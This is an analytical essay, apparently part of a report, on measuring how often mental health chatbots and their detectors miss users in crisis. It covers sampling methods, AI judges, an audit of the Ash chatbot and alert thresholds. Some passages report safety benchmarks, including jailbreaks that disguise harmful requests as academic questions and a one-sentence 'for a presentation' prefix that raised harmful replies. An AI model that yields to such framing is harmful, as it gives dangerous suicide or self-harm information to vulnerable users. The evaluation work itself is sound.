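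Prevalence here is about 0.44%, much higher than in ChatGPT's messages. Even so, a simple random sample of 4,500 would contain only 20 crises on average, about two of them missed. The stratified sample contained 210 crises, including ten that were missed.

The estimate is least certain for the last group. The clinicians found no crises in 3,000 of its conversations, but by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the group could still contain one. That would add 950 missed crises and bring the false negative rate to 25% (1,350 out of 5,350). Even a single crisis in the sample would have counted as 317 and raised the estimate from 9% to 15%.

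The middle group adds uncertainty too. With ten crises found in 1,000 conversations, the true share could be 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 190 to 730 missed crises. Even if the last group contained none, the false negative rate could be about 5% to 15%. Clinicians would have to read 28,500 conversations from the last group without finding a crisis to bring the upper estimate for that group down to 100.

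Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested stratified sampling on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human annotators had judged toxic. A simple keyword filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, though its accuracy was nearly 95%. The best version of stratified sampling halved the number of labels needed to measure how many toxic comments remained. (They call the share of toxic comments among the unfiltered ones, 4.1%, the "false negative rate". In the sense used here, the filter's false negative rate was 67%.)

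The gain was larger in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which describes a model that finds paragraphs about wages in interview notes. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. The gain for a crisis detector would depend on how well its scores separate missed crises from everything else.

Statisticians usually divide the labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which they estimate from a small pilot sample. When crises are rare, the pilot may contain none from the low-scoring group. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the rule assigns no further labels to that group, even though it could contain the most missed crises. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each group's pilot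 results.

Pinterest does something similar without fixed groups, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each day, the company picks posts with a probability based on their views and a model's risk score, then divides each post's contribution by its probability of selection. Using the risk score increased the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

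The formula adds a small constant to every risk score so that every post in the pool has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of crisis that reviewers had no chance of drawing. In simulations, a much less accurate risk score made the confidence interval 63% wider but added almost no bias. Sampling too heavily from high-scoring posts made the estimates worse, because the few violations found among low-scoring posts then had very large weights.

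### What a second detector adds

Crises in the low-scoring group are hard to find because the detector's scores do little to show which of those conversations contain one. A second detector that works differently could help. Suppose the 950,000 low-scoring conversations contain 100 crises, and an AI judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.2% screens them all. It would flag 90 of the crises and about 7,600 harmless conversations. If clinicians then read 1,000 of the flagged conversations, they would find about 12 crises. A random sample of 3,000 conversations from the whole low-scoring group would most likely contain none.

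The operator would still need a sample of the conversations that neither detector flagged. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg–Greenes correction that handles several screening tests together. With two detectors, it would estimate the share of conversations that contain a crisis for each of the four combinations of results, including the one where both are negative.

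Researchers can skip that last group if the two detectors' misses are independent. They can then measure the first detector against only the crises that the second one finds. Suppose there are 1,000 crises, and the first detector misses 10% of them. If the second finds 800, the first will have missed about 80 of those, which is also 10%.

Now suppose 900 of the 1,000 crises are in plain words and 100 are in slang that neither detector recognises. The first detector catches 95% of the plain ones and none of the others, so its actual false negative rate is 14.5%. But the measured rate is only 5%, because it is based on the crises the second detector finds, which are all in plain words. Ecologists who estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing face the same problem with animals that never enter a trap. Adding a third detector would not help if it also failed to recognise the slang.

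AI judges may well share such blind spots, since developers train them on similar text. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade 3,000 chatbot messages. The three agreed well on whether a crisis was present, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much less on how well the chatbot had responded. The Google model marked 9.7% of the replies in crisis situations as failures, and the Anthropic model marked 30.8%.

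Averaging the three scores would reduce the lenient judge's errors but not remove them. The judges' high agreement on crises is encouraging, but they would also agree if they all overlooked the same slang. Keeman and Keeman compared the judges with only one psychologist's ratings, and they treat their results as directional.

If clinicians label the flagged conversations but an AI judge's verdict is the final label for the unflagged ones, any crisis that both the detector and the judge miss counts as a correct negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

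### Correcting an AI judge's errors

An operator can have clinicians check a sample of the judge's labels and adjust for its mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction does this using the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A newer method, prediction-powered inference, uses the average difference between the clinicians' labels and the judge's:

estimate = judge's positive rate in all conversations + average of (clinician's label − judge's label) in the sample

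Suppose a judge reads a million unflagged conversations, 500 of which contain a crisis, and marks 0.85% of the million as crises. Clinicians then read a random 10,000 of these conversations and find five crises, while the judge marked 85 in the same sample. If a label is 1 for a crisis and 0 otherwise, the clinicians' label minus the judge's averages −0.80 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 0.85% gives an estimate of 0.05%, which matches the true rate.

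Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the clinicians label a random sample. They also prove that in large samples it varies less than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. But when crises are rare, it can be less precise than an estimate from the clinicians' labels alone. If the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.2%, their formula gives a standard error of 0.089 percentage points, compared with 0.022 for the labels alone.

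The trouble comes from the judge's false positives, which outnumber crises by about 16 to 1 and vary in number from sample to sample. PPI++, a tuned version of the method, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best factor is about 0.06, so the judge has little effect on the estimate. The gain is equivalent to having about 6% more clinician labels. Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels the tuned version reaches the theoretical limit in large samples, so a better formula wouldn't get much more from the same data.

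The same judge is far more useful for choosing which conversations clinicians read, because about 6% of those it flags would contain a crisis. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) distinguishes between using automatic scores to select items to label and using them to calculate the estimate. When crises are rare, most of the benefit comes from selecting the items.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with human labels alone and reaches a similar result. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, its formula implies that the correction helps only if the judge's error rate is below roughly the share being measured. If that share is 0.05%, both sensitivity and specificity would have to be at least 99.95%. The paper also recommends a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the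 judge's measured error rates. Without that uncertainty, an operator whose judge read ten million conversations could report a very narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the sample that clinicians check to come from the real conversations being measured. Suppose an operator instead uses an enriched set that is half crises. The judge in the example would mark 49.9% of that set as crises and the clinicians 50%, so the correction would add 0.1 percentage points and the estimate would be 0.95% instead of 0.05%. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't have this problem, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the enriched set as in real conversations.

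A judge's error rates may differ between chatbots, because one system's output can be harder to grade than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when grading one model's answers and 0.38 when grading another's. Using the same error rates for two models can make the better one appear worse. An operator that wants to know whether a new chatbot version has fewer unhandled crises should therefore check the judge separately on each version.

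Pinterest has people check a random part of the daily sample its AI labels, and uses their checks to re-estimate the AI's error rates. Dobi and colleagues watch false positives most closely, because false positives distort the count of a rare violation more than misses do.

### When clinicians disagree

All of these methods rely on the clinicians' labels being correct. In the stratified example, each harmless conversation wrongly labelled a crisis in the low-scoring group adds 317 missed crises to the estimate. If clinicians mislabelled one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would find about three false crises among the 3,000 they read, and the estimated false negative rate would rise from 9% to 25%.

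Stamatis and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 97% of conversations that an AI judge had already flagged as suspicious. If two reviewers disagreed on 3% of the low-scoring group, the 90 disputed conversations would represent 28,500, more than six times all the crises in the estimate. Reviewers would surely disagree less often about ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets. Still, an operator should have a second and third clinician read every apparent crisis in that group, which takes little time because there are so few.

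That removes false crises but doesn't find real ones that the first reader overlooked. An operator could estimate how many crises readers overlook by mixing known crises into the sample. These should be subtle, since readers are most likely to overlook the same indirect wording that the detector missed.

Many studies use only one human annotator. In Microsoft's study, one person provided all 2,959 human labels used to validate and test the detectors. An AI judge's labels matched that person's 92.4% of the time, but no second annotator checked the labels to show how much of the 7.6% disagreement was the judge's error.

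### Privacy and opt-in samples

In the stratified example, clinicians read 4,290 conversations without a crisis to find 210 with one. Most of those 4,290 would be private conversations that the detector hadn't flagged. Akpinar and colleagues note that reading even flagged conversations may be undesirable or infeasible where privacy matters. They suggest testing detectors on synthetic and outside data instead, but add that a detector's calibration may not carry over to real traffic. Their own detectors use only the chatbot's replies, which reduces the need for users' text, but most evidence of a crisis is in what the user wrote.

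Public collections of conversations are not a good substitute. WildChat, which the Microsoft team used, had already been filtered for toxic content and personal information, which might have removed some crises. Another collection contains only excerpts that users of the companion app Replika chose to post on Reddit.

An operator could ask its users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If people in crisis opt in less often than others, the sample will contain fewer crises. The measured false negative rate need not change as a result, but it will if willingness to share is linked to how people express themselves. The earlier detector misses 1% of explicit crises and 30% of ambiguous ones, so its false negative rate is 15.5% on a service where the two are equally common. If people who are explicit opt in twice as often as those who are ambiguous, the measured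 rate will be 10.7%. Reading more of the opt-in conversations would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias.

### Crises that never reach the transcript

Even a clinician who read every conversation would miss the crises that left no trace in the text. A user may ask for help with a cover letter on the day they are planning to kill themselves, and give no sign of it. The Ash user who wrote in a private code of shapes and colours is a borderline case. The code's meaning was in an earlier message, so a reviewer who saw only a later conversation might well have labelled it harmless.

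A detector that reads only text can't be expected to flag users who are in crisis but don't express it, so leaving their conversations out is reasonable when judging the detector. Leaving them out matters more when judging how many people the service protects. If 100 users are in crisis, 60 express it and the detector catches 54 of those, its false negative rate is 10%, but 46 of the 100 go unflagged. Finding the 40 who don't express it would require information from outside the chat, such as a survey of users or health records.

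## What did an audit of 20,000 real conversations find?

In an audit of 20,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, clinicians found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, and none in which a suicidal user went without such resources. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, released the study in January 2026 and later revised it. They count both suicidal thoughts and non-suicidal self-injury (deliberate self-harm without intent to die) as crises.

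The audit found three failures in 20,000 conversations, but few of those conversations contained a crisis, and clinicians read only 344 of them. Nobody counted the crises that Ash's classifier caught, so its false negative rate can only be roughly estimated. The classifier probably missed between a fifth and two fifths of the crises, but the chatbot's own replies made up for nearly all the misses that clinicians confirmed.

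### What the revision changed

The January version reports that Ash had a false negative rate of "0/20,000 (0%) for suicide risk". This rate divides missed cases by all conversations, so a chatbot that never offered anyone help would have a rate of only about 1% if suicide risk were as common as it was in Ash's conversations.

The revised abstract instead divides the three failures by the 800 conversations that an AI judge flagged, and presents the result as a rate within the audit's own pipeline. The revision also adds a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians labelled in a blinded review. (Blinding normally means reviewers can't see the automated systems' verdicts.) The January version compared Ash with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the revision adds DeepSeek V3, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

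### How Ash did on the benchmarks

Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash on four published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. They tested the chatbot alone, without the classifier that runs beside it in the app. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the replies.

One benchmark has 30 questions about suicide, ranging from requests for national statistics to requests for dangerous information. Clinicians had rated the risk of each question in an earlier study. The researchers asked each model every question 100 times and recorded how often it answered directly. The next table shows the January results. The figures for the two highest risk levels are averages of the published results for individual questions.

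| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 0.2% | 0% | 14% | 0.2% |
| High | 5 | 0% | 34% | 79% | 56% |
| Medium | 10 | 18% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Low | 5 | 27% | 89% | 93% | 92% |
| Very low | 4 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 30 | 11% | 54% | 68% | 60% |

GPT-5 became steadily less direct as the risk rose, while Ash answered the safest questions less often than the medium-risk ones. These results don't support the January version's claim that Ash adjusts its directness to the level of risk more appropriately than a general-purpose model. Ash was simply more cautious, which may suit a mental health app. It did engage when users asked for help. All of its direct answers to medium-risk questions were responses to two questions in which the user wanted advice about suicidal thoughts.

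Another benchmark, from the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, covers suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. A reply counts as harmful if it contains information that could enable one of these behaviours or presents it positively. The researchers ran the prompts as written, then again with a sentence claiming that the information was for a presentation.

| Harmful replies | Ash | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
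|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, original prompts | 0.4% | 12% | 44% | 29% |
| Suicide and self-harm, "for a presentation" | 10% | 13% | 54% | 23% |
| All three subjects, original prompts | 6.2% | 20.3% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| All three subjects, "for a presentation" | 12.3% | 30.7% | 68.7% | 39.3% |

On the original prompts, Ash also beat the models added in the revision, with 6.2% harmful replies against 18.0% to 52.0% for the six general-purpose models. But adding one sentence to the prompts raised Ash's rate for suicide and self-harm 25-fold, nearly to GPT-5's level. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on phrasing, and this benchmark doesn't measure how often real users phrase requests each way.

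The other two benchmarks were so easy that they didn't separate the models. On clearly unsafe prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Ash replied safely 1,999 times out of 2,000 and the GPT-5 models did so every time. On a set of jailbreaks, in which the user disguises a request as an academic question, Ash failed twice in 2,000 attempts, GPT-5 failed once and GPT-5.2 failed 15 times.

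### From 20,000 conversations to three failures

For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. An AI judge read each conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then read each conversation that the judge had flagged but Ash's classifier had not, and decided whether it contained a crisis. If it did, the researchers checked whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources, such as the 988 hotline.

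| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flags needed from the judge's four readings | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, the classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Left for clinicians to read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Crises the clinicians confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Crises without crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

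(Elsewhere the paper gives the number of conversations reviewed as 343.)

The stricter rule in December saved the clinicians a lot of reading. They confirmed a crisis in 51% of the conversations they read, up from 16% in September. But they no longer saw conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice. All three failures came from September, and the December search may have found none partly because it was narrower.

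In one of the three, the only sign of a crisis was the letters "SH" in the user's last message, which the clinicians agreed could mean self-harm. In another, Ash urged the user to contact someone and got a commitment to do so, but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash helped a user through an urge to cut, and the user later left a comment thanking Ash and saying the urge had gone away.

Early versions of the paper describe these as edge cases more than true false negatives. That is a fair description of how badly Ash served the three users, but a poor reason to discount the cases in the error rate, because the researchers had defined a failure as a crisis in which the user received no resources. The 77 successes passed the same narrow test, and some of those replies might look worse on a closer reading.

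Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number can be misleading. Insel (2026), a psychiatrist who led the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, writes in *Chatbot Safety* that there is little evidence that displaying a hotline works. In the one study of uptake he cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked how many called. The audit measures whether Ash offered help, which is easier to count than whether users received it.

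### Three failures, three rates

The same three failures give rates that differ 250-fold, depending on the denominator.

| Denominator | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | failures per conversation |
| 800 conversations the judge flagged | 0.38% | failures among suspected crises |
| 80 crises the classifier missed | 3.75% | how often the chatbot also failed after a classifier miss |

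The 0.015% implies about 150 such failures in a million conversations, but says little about how safe a person in crisis is.

The 0.38% is the share of flagged conversations in which Ash failed. Some flagged conversations were harmless, so the rate depends on how readily the judge flags them. If the researchers had applied December's rule to both months, the judge would have flagged about 480 conversations instead of 800. If those still included all three failures, the rate would have been 0.6%, even though Ash's responses were the same.

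The 3.75% figure is the closest to a false negative rate, since all 80 conversations in the denominator were confirmed crises. It measures only how often the chatbot failed as a backup, in cases the classifier had already missed. With three failures in 80, the 95% confidence interval is 0.8% to 10.6%. All three failures involved self-harm, but the failure rate for suicide risk is uncertain too. If half of the 80 crises involved suicide risk, zero failures in 40 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

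Insel cites the 0.38% figure and calls the results reassuring. He adds that the judge may have missed some crises, so the reported data are "a lower bound". Stamatis and colleagues also call their estimate a lower bound, because clinicians read only a selected subset.

### The crises nobody counted

To calculate the whole system's false negative rate, the researchers would have to divide its failures by the total number of crises. They confirmed 80 crises, but most of the others are probably among the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged. Clinicians didn't read those, presumably because the classifier's banner had already offered help.

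The next table, which is not from the study, shows what the error rates would be for different numbers of crises, assuming the judge flagged them all.

| Crises in the 20,000 conversations | Basis | Missed by the classifier | Missed by the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0% prevalence, as in the random sample | 40% | 1.5% |
| 432 | 2.2% prevalence, the top of that sample's confidence interval | 19% | 0.7% |
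| 536 | all 456 unread conversations were crises | 15% | 0.6% |

The last row is the most favourable to Ash and the least likely. If there were 536 crises, prevalence would be 2.7%, and a random sample of 600 conversations would contain about 16. The clinicians found six, and the chance of finding six or fewer would be about 0.4%.

The first row may slightly overstate the miss rates. It implies that only 120 of the 456 conversations (26%) were crises, but conversations that two systems flagged should be crises at least as often as those that only the judge flagged. Applying the clinicians' confirmation rates for each month (16% and 51%) to the 456 gives about 129 crises, which brings the total to 209. The classifier would then have missed 38% of them and the whole system 1.4%.

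That leaves roughly 19% to 38% for the classifier and 0.7% to 1.4% for the whole system. The second range is less certain than it looks because it depends on three failures. With 200 crises, chance alone would widen the 1.5% to about 0.3% to 4.4%.

Clinicians could have narrowed the range with little effort by reading a random 100 of the 456. If 60 had been crises, the classifier's false negative rate would have been about 23%, plus or minus three percentage points. They could also have estimated how often the banner appeared unnecessarily, which the audit did not measure.

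A classifier that misses a fifth or more of crises is a weak safeguard by itself. Some of the misses may be mild or indirect cases, since the clinicians looked for any suicidal thoughts or self-harm, not only emergencies. There were few failures because the chatbot itself offered resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed crises that the classifier missed. If Slingshot changed the chatbot's model and kept the classifier, the number of failures might rise.

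Stamatis and colleagues say the results could also differ for psychiatric patients recently discharged from care and for people with acute psychosis, mania or severe substance abuse.

### How many crises could the judge have missed?

These estimates assume that the judge found every crisis. The only direct test of that assumption is the random sample of 600 conversations, in which clinicians found six crises. They read those conversations whether or not the judge had flagged them.

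| | Crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Judge did not flag | 0 | 589 | 589 |
| Total | 6 | 594 | 600 |

The judge had a sensitivity of 100% (6 of 6) and a specificity of 99.2% (589 of 594). Its precision was only 55% (6 of 11), with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 83%.

None of the 589 conversations that the judge passed contained a crisis, but by the rule of three, up to about 0.5% of such conversations could. The judge passed 19,200 conversations in the audit, so it could have missed nearly 100 crises. If Ash had offered no resources in a tenth of those, it would have failed about 13 times instead of three.

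The judge's instructions, printed in the paper, make some misses likely. Under them, the judge should not flag self-harm urges that a user is actively resisting with coping strategies. It should also treat a user's promise not to act as strong evidence of safety, usually enough to leave a conversation unflagged even if the user has passive thoughts of death. The user whom Ash talked out of cutting nearly fit the first exception, so the judge may have left other conversations like that one unflagged.

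The instructions also told the judge that Ash's detection system had not flagged the conversation, which was false for 456 of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. This could have made the judge less likely to flag a conversation, though the study did not test this.

Ash may also be most likely to fail in the crises that the judge overlooked. Ash and the judge are both language models, so they may fail to recognise the same wording. If so, Ash's failure rate would be higher among the overlooked crises than the 3.75% among those the judge found.

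### What six crises can show

Ash offered crisis resources in all six crises in the random sample. The revised abstract reports this as zero end-to-end false negatives, with an upper limit of 0.50%. That limit comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 600 conversations), so it applies to failures per conversation. Only 1% of the conversations contained a crisis, so failures in 0.5% of conversations would mean that Ash failed in half of all crises.

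A limit on the false negative rate has to use the six crises:

upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 46%

This is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, matching the 54.1% lower limit on the judge's sensitivity. A one-sided limit, the kind the rule of three approximates, would be 39%. Either way, the sample rules out only very poor performance. A chatbot that failed in one crisis out of five would have a 26% chance of handling all six correctly.

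At Ash's prevalence, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 random conversations, and find no failures, to bring the one-sided limit down to 3%.

The sample is more informative about prevalence and the judge's specificity, because all 600 conversations help to estimate prevalence and 594 help to estimate specificity. It also makes the favourable assumption about the 456 unread conversations hard to defend. Readers of the January version had no way to check that assumption.

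### Do benchmarks misestimate real performance?

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets "may misestimate" how deployed systems perform, but they don't say in which direction. On the benchmark, 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful, while its failure rate per conversation was 0.015%. The two figures measure different things, so the first being about 400 times the second doesn't show that the benchmark exaggerated the danger by that much.

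| | Benchmarks | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| System | chatbot alone | chatbot and classifier |
| Material | prompts that researchers wrote | conversations with Ash's users |
| Share that is risky | most prompts | about 1% of conversations |
| What counts as a failure | a direct or harmful answer, depending on the benchmark | no crisis resources after a crisis |
| Who decides | GPT-4o | an AI judge, then clinicians |

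Prevalence alone could explain the whole gap between the benchmark and the audit. Suppose one Ash conversation in 400 contained a request like those in the benchmark, and the chatbot gave a harmful answer to 6.2% of those requests, the same rate as on the benchmark. Harmful answers would then appear in about 0.016% of all conversations, almost exactly the audit's figure.

Measuring failures as a share of crises removes most of the apparent contradiction. The whole system probably failed in about 0.7% to 1.4% of crises. On the benchmark's suicide and self-harm prompts, the chatbot gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time with the original wording and 10% with the presentation excuse. The audit's estimate falls between those two rates, so it isn't evidence that the benchmark was too harsh or too lenient.

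Even this comparison is unreliable, because the benchmark and the audit measure different outcomes. A reply that gives dangerous information and then a hotline number would fail the benchmark and pass the audit. In one conversation, Ash helped a user resist an urge to cut but didn't mention a hotline. That reply failed the audit but would probably have passed the benchmark.

The benchmark prompts also differ from real conversations in that they mostly ask for information, while a person in crisis may disclose a feeling without asking for anything. The audit can't show how the chatbot would have done without the classifier, because the study doesn't report what the chatbot wrote in the 456 conversations where the banner appeared.

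The researchers could test their claim by changing one thing at a time. They could run the benchmark prompts through the full app to measure what the classifier adds, and use GPT-4o to grade the chatbot's replies in real crises for harmful information by the benchmark's criteria. If the rate of harmful replies differed between real crises and benchmark prompts under the same system and grading, the difference would come from the cases.

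*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes a comparison much closer to this. Its researchers simulated deployment by testing a new model on a uniform sample of real traffic, then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. They also checked predictions from a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Among misbehaviours whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and where the two methods could be compared, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, more often than the challenging prompts did.

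The simulation also estimated the size of the rates more accurately in all four categories that had changed by that much and allowed a comparison. It did better in only two of the five categories that had changed less. There are few categories in each group, and they cover misbehaviour by the model in general, not missed crises. Still, these results are better evidence than the Ash study that difficult prompts can mislead a developer about real use, because both methods were used to predict the same outcome.

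## How many false alarms are worth one caught crisis?

An operator can nearly always make a detector miss fewer crises by lowering its threshold, the score a message needs to be flagged. But the detector will then also flag more harmless messages, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

The next table shows how an invented detector scored a million messages, 500 of them crises. The last two columns apply if the operator flags a given score band and every band above it.

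| Score band | Messages in band | Crises in band | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 1,000 | 300 | 60% | 99.93% |
| High | 9,000 | 150 | 90% | 99.0% |
| Medium | 90,000 | 40 | 98% | 90.0% |
| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who advertised "98% sensitivity and 99.93% specificity" would be combining results from two thresholds that no operator can use at once.

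When the detector is a large language model, changing its instructions can have the same effect as moving a threshold. In an experiment published through ETH Zurich, five clinical experts labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk. The researchers ran a single model on the segments with five prompts, each more sensitive than the last. The false negative rate fell from 87% to 0%, while false alarms rose. Because the model itself stayed the same, a false negative rate reported without the prompt would have meant very little.

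One of the more sensitive prompts caught 98.9% of the crises, which is consistent with missing one out of about 90. If so, the difference between 98.9% and 100% is a single segment, and nearly half the segments were crises, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic.

The model's errors were concentrated in segments that the clinicians disagreed about, and the Zurich researchers conclude that most errors reflect uncertainty that no model could remove. That is plausible for the middle prompts, but it can hardly explain why the model misses 87% of crises with one prompt, unless the clinicians disagreed about most of those crises.

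Different models also flag crises at different rates. The three AI judges that Keeman and Keeman compared marked 16.2%, 12.0% and 10.7% of the same 3,000 items as crises. All three gave the same verdict on 93% of items, so they seem to differ mainly in how readily they flag an item.

Perfect sensitivity is easy to reach and means little without the false alarm rate. *Copewell* (2026), which describes a mental wellness system built from several AI agents, reports that the system's detector caught all 30 crisis cases in testing but also tended to flag harmless exaggeration.

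### When to flag a message

Suppose a message has probability p of being a crisis. Flagging it does harm only if it is harmless, and leaving it does harm only if it is a crisis:

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of not flagging = p × cost of a miss

Flagging has the lower expected cost when:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

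If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any message with a probability of crisis above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. This means accepting up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more crisis. Prevalence affects how many messages reach the threshold, but not where the threshold should be.

The "cost of a miss" is the harm that a flag would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm of the crisis. If a banner does nothing for the people who see it, failing to show it does no harm, and no false alarms are worth accepting. A miss also does less harm when the person gets the same help another way. In the Ash audit, the chatbot itself offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed crises that the classifier missed. If a banner's only benefit is to provide those resources, it would have added something in three of the 80. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would then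 shrink to about 38 to 1, and the threshold would rise from 0.1% to 2.6%.

The rule also needs the probability that a message in real traffic is a crisis, and a score from a test set enriched with crises overstates it. If half the test messages were crises, a score of 50% means that the message is equally typical of crises and harmless messages. In traffic where one message in 2,000 is a crisis, such a message has a 0.05% chance of being one. A message would need a score of about 67% to have a 0.1% chance, assuming that crises and harmless messages in traffic resemble those in the test set. An operator who set the detector's threshold at 0.1% without converting the scores would flag almost every message.

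### Why the average predictive value misleads

The share of flags that are correct is an average over all flagged messages, and messages that score just above the threshold are much less likely to be crises than the highest-scoring ones. Whether to lower the threshold depends only on the additional messages that would be flagged.

The next table uses the same invented detector. The weighted total counts each false alarm as 1 and each missed crisis as 1,000. If the detector flagged nothing, the total would be 500,000.

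| Lowest band flagged | Crises as a share of that band | False alarms per crisis in that band | Share of all flags that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 30% | 2 | 30% | 200,700 |
| High | 1.7% | 59 | 4.5% | 59,550 |
| Medium | 0.04% | 2,249 | 0.49% | 109,510 |
| Low | 0.001% | 89,999 | 0.05% | 999,500 |

The operator should stop flagging after the high band. Flagging the medium band too would catch 40 more crises but add 89,960 false alarms. That is 2,249 per crisis, more than twice as many as the operator was willing to accept. Overall, 0.49% of flags would still be correct, nearly five times the 0.1% threshold, but only because flags above the medium band are more accurate.

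Real data show the same drop. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* ranks US veterans by their risk of suicide after leaving hospital. Of the 10% with the highest scores, 1.43% died by suicide within 180 days, and of the top 20%, 0.81% did. Among 100,000 patients, that would mean about 143 deaths in the 10,000 with the highest scores and about 20 in the next 10,000. A hospital that extended a programme from the top 10% to the top 20% would add patients with a risk of about 0.2%, roughly a quarter of the 0.81% average for the whole top 20%.

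### Banners, reviewers, parents and police

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag, so one detector may need several thresholds. The ratios below are invented, but their order is probably right.

| Response to a flag | Harm prevented per true crisis ÷ harm per false alarm | Respond when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Human review | 1,000 | 0.1% |
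| Message to a parent | 20 | 4.8% |
| Police visit | 2 | 33% |

The banner's threshold is lower than the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.05%. If the ratio were right, a company like OpenAI could show the helpline to everyone without using a detector. A permanent link in a menu would be a sensible way to do that, but users would stop reading a banner that appeared on every reply. The rule treats all false alarms as equally harmful, when in practice the ten-thousandth may do more damage than the first.

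With human review, false alarms mainly take up reviewers' time. At two minutes a message, 1,000 false alarms take about 33 hours to read, so an operator that accepts the ratio in the table is willing to use most of a working week to catch one more crisis. If its reviewers have fewer hours than that, the operator has to set the threshold by how many messages they can read, as the Ash auditors did when they made their rule for clinician review stricter.

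Having a clinician review alerts can keep false alarms from leading to unnecessary phone calls. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of a chatbot for depression and anxiety, 8% of participants triggered at least one alert from a deliberately sensitive classifier. A clinician read every alert, and none met the study's standard for a phone call. The false alarms had little effect on participants, but the study had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who would have created more work for reviewers.

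### Do the responses help?

Insel notes that there is little evidence that showing people a helpline helps them. For a user in Poland, a banner with an American number has a drawback and no benefit. Researchers quoted in Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* found that most of the chatbots they tested gave crisis numbers for the United States, and only just over half could give the right number even when told the researchers' location.

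The evidence for contact with a person is stronger. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues) draws on two pooled analyses of randomised trials. In nine trials, follow-up by postcard, phone or home visit reduced suicide attempts by 17% (95% confidence interval 3% to 29%). In ten trials, cognitive behavioural therapy reduced them by 53% (27% to 70%). Most of this evidence comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Someone whose chatbot flags a message has not asked for a phone call and may respond differently to one.

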